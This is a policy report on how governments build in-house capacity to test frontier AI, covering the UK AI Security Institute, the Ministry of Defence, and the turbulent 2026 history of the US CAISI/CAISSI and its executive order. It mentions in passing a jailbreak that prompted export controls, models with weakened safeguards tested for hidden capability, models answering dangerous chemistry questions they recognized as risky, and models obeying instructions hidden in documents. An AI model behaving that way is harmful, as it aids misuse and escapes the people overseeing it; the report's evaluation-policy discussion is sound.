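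For technical jobs, the AI Security Institute also accepts almost all nationalities and sponsors visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Applicants take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. Everyone needs a basic identity and criminal record check, but not every role requires a security clearance. A foreign researcher can therefore start by testing commercial models, which are not state secrets.

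She would have to wait for access to secrets, because the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest requires 10. The institute needs some staff who already hold clearances so that it can compare its test results with secret intelligence.

### Staff, budget and links to the secret agencies

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $88 million). ABC News puts the budget of the equivalent American center at about one-eighth of that. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also announced a £40 million unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will need some of the same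 specialists as the institute.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has close links to the intelligence world. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the National Security Agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* also reports a plan to exchange staff with the American testing center. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. These agencies can use its results without each hiring a full testing team.

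The institute can also reach the prime minister. In November 2026 its directors sent him a letter on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the institute gave him a second opinion from people those companies don't employ.

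Keeping senior people has been harder. Beaumont had left the director's job by September 2026. That month Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had led a team at OpenAI, gave up her full-time role for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, and it had recently been looking for a research director. A testing team of about 100 can keep working after such departures if its methods are well documented, but it may lose the personal contacts that help it get access to models.

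### When Britain loses access to a model

The institute depends on companies to let it test their models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings within six days of the announcement. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models until American officials had tested them.

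The loss was only partial. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name every model. He conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent such arrangements are.

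A voluntary system may also make the institute reluctant to offend companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Its dependence on their cooperation has not stopped the institute from finding major safety gaps in every leading model it tested or from publishing much of its research. In a June debate, a member of Parliament asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent dangerous releases. Such a law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but a company could respond by not selling the model there.

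Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away.

### The Ministry of Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence is less advanced. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) calls the ministry's work on responsible AI "formative" and sets three tasks: recruit outside experts, train some existing staff to a high level, and make everyone else literate in AI. The ministry wants to become an "intelligent customer", which means much the same as a smart buyer.

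Seventeen defense organizations, from the Army to a state-owned steelmaker, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers make sure that rules and procedures exist, but they do not develop, test or certify systems. In some organizations, technical experts help them on top of their normal jobs. The organizations said dedicated teams would be valuable. Over half had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. These findings come from the officers' own annual statements and may be too favorable.

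It is unclear how many AI specialists the ministry employs. The armed forces have tried to speed up recruitment in cyber, a related field. In February 2025 the government announced a direct route for cyber specialists, with about a month of basic training instead of 10 weeks. Starting pay is more than £40,000, with up to £25,000 extra for skills. With the full supplement, pay would match the lowest salary at the AI Security Institute, but the ministry would still struggle to hire an experienced model tester away from the institute.

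### Which features could other countries copy?

Conscription makes much of the Israeli system possible by giving the army first choice of talented 18-year-olds and a large reserve of former soldiers, which a volunteer force can't copy. Israel's small size also helps. Many of its engineers served together, so a commander who needs a language-model expert may already know one.

A military can pay for degrees in return for service without conscription, as the American armed forces already do. But the American forces usually assign the graduates to lead troops, while Talpiot and the Technion program assign theirs to technical work. An American program as large as Talpiot relative to population would take about 1,700 recruits a year, more than the 1,000 a year that the civilian Tech Force planned to hire. Fewer Americans might accept a nine-year commitment, though, because Israelis who turn Talpiot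 down usually have to serve for two or three years anyway.

Party control gives China's government power over companies that democracies would not want to copy. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's ban in court, but a Chinese company in its position would have much less chance of winning. Companies that can't safely refuse the military may also hide their products' faults from it. A government can buy openly from small suppliers without such power, as the Defense Innovation Unit has done for years.

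Other governments could copy most of the British institute's staffing methods. A technical allowance works within an ordinary civil service pay scale, and unclassified testing gives foreign researchers useful work before they qualify for a clearance. Scale is a bigger obstacle than pay or clearances, because about 100 people can serve a few senior decision-makers but can't work alongside every program office in a defense ministry. Like Britain, most American allies could test only the models that American companies, and sometimes the White House, let them examine.

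## Whether agencies need their own frontier AI experts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a smaller US counterpart to Britain's testing institute, tests frontier models on about $10 million a year. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing its results and had to share its role with the National Security Agency (NSA). The government renamed it CAISSI that autumn. Its record is the best available evidence on how much frontier AI expertise a government needs in-house, though well-informed people disagree about the answer.

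### Three positions

Advocates of in-house teams want the government to employ people who can run a frontier model, invent new tests for it and work out why it fails. Chris Fall, who led CAISI for a few months in 2026, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants "access to all the models" on the market, ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports. The best argument for in-house teams is that companies can't test for dangers they aren't allowed to know about. Only a cleared tester can check whether a model would find a flaw in a classified network. A team that works with these models every week could also answer urgent questions, such as whether the jailbreak that led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 worked on rival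 models.

Others think an agency needs only enough expertise to be a smart buyer. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, comes close to this view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. He describes the government as a large customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", and asks how it can learn to trust AI it didn't build. On the smart-buyer view, a defense ministry doesn't have to know why a model misreads a report, as long as it can measure how often this happens, reject the model and switch to another. That takes testers, engineers and contracting staff in every office that buys AI, and a research group in Washington can't supply them. They are also easier to hire than leading researchers.

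Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, would leave more of the work to industry. In *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), he told FedScoop that Scale could "easily" build tests in any field the government cares about, while officials interpret the results and make policy. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety and that government testing is mainly useful as a head start on what is coming. The case for relying on industry is that new models appear every few months, and a civil service team that can't match company salaries may never catch up with them.

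### What CAISI does in an evaluation

CAISI can download an open model such as DeepSeek's and run it on its own chips, but it needs a company's permission to test an unreleased one. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

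The companies also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests to write attack code. A tester who sees only the refusals learns how well the safeguards work, but almost nothing about what the model could do for someone who got around them. If a version without safeguards completes 60 of the same 100 requests, officials know how much the safeguards are holding back. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

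CAISI then compares the model with others on a set of benchmarks, as it did with DeepSeek's. Although CAISI is the government's main in-house team, it depends on outside organizations for some of these benchmarks. NIST (2026) lists partners that include the evaluation group METR, the RAND Corporation and the biosecurity organization SecureBio.

Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI leads. It began in November 2024, and its first members included the Pentagon's central AI office, the NSA and the Energy Department, whose laboratories have nuclear weapons expertise, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were participating. The State Department was not on NIST's March list, although its diplomats would have to negotiate any agreement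 on AI.

In-house AI expertise costs very little. CAISSI's entire budget would pay for about 50 people at the federal pay ceiling, with nothing left for computing power. The Accenture order to integrate the Pentagon's data platform could cost 16 times that budget each year.

### CAISI's difficult year

The center has had three leaders since April, counting the acting one, and several officials now have a claim to supervise it.

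| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The White House forces out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Fall replaces him. |
| May | CAISI announces its new company agreements. The White House has it take the announcement down. |
| June | Trump signs an executive order and a memorandum on AI and national security. Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing. |
| After a few months | Fall resigns. The head of NIST becomes acting director. |
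| Autumn | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). |
| October | The Information, a technology news site, reports that three senior officials will move to the White House. |
| November | The Associated Press reports that the White House has asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. |

About six months before the October move, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to a Commerce Department official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. It is unclear whether Kirsten Davies, who replaced Cairncross in November, will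 take over his share of the supervision.

Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Killian panel benefited from that kind of access in 1954. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass it or a favored company. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the center no longer publishes its assessments.

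### The executive order and the June memorandum

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It told the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only had to be consulted. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the officials he must consult on that decision include nobody from the Commerce Department.

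The order also called for a voluntary arrangement with developers, which should work roughly like this:

1. A company asks the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model.
2. Government testers measure the model's cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner receives it.
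4. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

The order rules out any mandatory license or approval, so a company can decline to take part. It also considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

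The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on June 5 and mostly concerns the government's own use of AI. It gave the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to draft standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also directed the NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies to offer companies joint red-teaming and help vetting their staff. The memorandum does not mention CAISI or include the commerce secretary among its 15 addressees. It replaced an October 2024 memorandum that had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main contact for companies volunteering for tests.

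The memorandum requires agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists. It gave the Office of Personnel Management until early October to start work on a reserve of outside experts whom agencies could call on. It also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range. Much of this depends on money that Congress may not have provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that the executive order leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work and with what resources.

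### Civilian or intelligence control

The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing, according to Hindustan Times. Some other officials were upset because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked that it get more resources and responsibilities. The company has worked with the center since 2024 and may find it more predictable than security officials who could delay a release.

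The NSA is a strong candidate to test the cyber abilities of frontier AI models. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can tell a dangerous attack from an impressive but useless one. They already have clearances and classified networks, which matter because a list of the abilities that alarm them would be useful to an adversary.

But the NSA also wants to use these models. Kosiba's talks with developers are partly meant to speed up the agency's purchases, and because the NSA collects intelligence by hacking, it may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret. CAISI, the civilian center, has no such reason for secrecy. It also covers subjects that the order leaves out, such as chemistry and biology, and it used to publish results that anyone could check. It would make sense for the NSA to test models' hacking abilities and CAISI to test everything else,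 but the administration has not publicly described such an arrangement.

### How testing works now

The White House finished the voluntary framework by early August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". In late August, Kosiba would not say which developers were participating. CAISI still evaluates models and has a role in the framework, Reuters reports, but how it and the NSA divide the work is unclear.

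The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. This is a serious gap because a company can't withdraw these models after release, so only a review beforehand could prevent harm. The exemption matters less while the most capable American models remain closed.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton has chaired since October, may change the arrangement again. Its reported vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, the director of OPM; and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. Its report will cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group includes the officials responsible for buying military AI and for federal hiring, so it could address the two together, which agencies usually don't. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,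 objected that Congress had not authorized it. A future president could easily dissolve it.

### Can officials trust company tests?

Relying on companies means assuming that their tests are mostly honest and relevant, and the evidence for that is mixed. CAISI found that DeepSeek's own results overstated its V4 model's abilities, but Britain's institute confirmed Anthropic's main claims about Mythos. No public study compares the claims of all the leading American developers with independent tests.

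The AI companies don't fully trust one another either. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI has a commercial reason to want rivals held to the same limits, since it paused training in September at some cost. But if a leading developer can't tell what the others are doing, an official who knows less can't.

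Hiring an outside auditor helps only if the auditor is independent of the company it audits. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Scale also has a conflict of interest because Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of it in 2025.

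In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a compromise in which the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the NSA's methods. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Liu accepts that adding a reviewer would take time. Thirty days is already short for testing agents, which act in many steps. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake in an earlier step.

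An in-house team removes the conflict of interest that arises when developers can dismiss their auditors, but it still needs access to the developers' models. Under the current order, a developer can refuse to give the government its model, just as it can dismiss an auditor. Only a law could stop a developer from doing either.

### Do the experts stay?

CAISI's turnover is weak evidence of whether frontier AI experts would stay in a stable government organization on a federal salary. Politics drove out its April director, who had just left Anthropic to take the job. The reasons for Fall's resignation are unclear, and the Associated Press reports other departures without giving a number. The turnover will probably still make the next candidate from a leading company more cautious.

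The center kept working through part of the upheaval, evaluating DeepSeek V4 in the month its director left and signing three agreements a few weeks later. A testing team can evidently keep working after losing its director, at least for a while, if it retains its tools, private benchmarks and senior testers.

A reserve of outside experts would reduce agencies' need to retain their own. It would probably have the same conflict of interest as the Army's Detachment 201, since many of the best candidates work for companies whose models they would judge. Turnover does the least harm to agencies that want only enough expertise to buy AI well, because an engineer who connects and tests commercial products is much easier to replace than one who can explain a new kind of failure.

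### Does secrecy weaken the review?

Some secrecy makes tests better because, as Fenkell points out, models learn widely distributed tests, which makes a high score less convincing. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST began a separate program in July that grades models on data it does not release.

Keeping the standard itself secret is harder to defend. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency knows enough to catch a mistake. The case of Iraq's aluminum tubes shows how long an error can last when most of the people who could correct it never see the evidence. By contrast, CAISI published its report on DeepSeek, so anyone could use it to check Lutnick's claim that American AI dominated.

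De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She suggests following the example of export controls, for which the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own methods classified. An AI threshold could name the kinds of automated attack that trigger a review without revealing the test questions. Measuring whether a model meets such a threshold is probably harder than measuring a chip machine's alignment error, because a model's score depends on the tools and time a tester allows. According to Semafor's column, the secrecy does less harm because the government doesn't yet have a mature method to hide. If that is right, outside criticism would be especially useful now. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump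 admin could be using AI framework* that a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework was under way by September.

### Can one team serve every agency?

TRAINS is the best argument for a central team. An expert at one of the Energy Department's laboratories can help CAISI design a test of AI models for nuclear risks, and all the member agencies can then use the results. If ten agencies each built their own team, they would compete for the same few people and repeat one another's work.

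A contractor can add to the central team's capacity, but more slowly than Fenkell suggests. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first product appeared 20 months later. This was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50 percent correct, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject and can use the benchmark on later models, so 20 months may be acceptable for a lasting test, but it would be far too long for a question about one new model.

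No central team can test every use of AI. The Pentagon's 378 reported uses are about nine times the number of evaluations CAISI had announced by May, though many of those uses don't involve frontier models. A central team has to test a model's general behavior only once, such as how easily it obeys instructions hidden in a document. But an agency's own staff have to check how the model summarizes their secret reports, because they know which mistakes would mislead an analyst.
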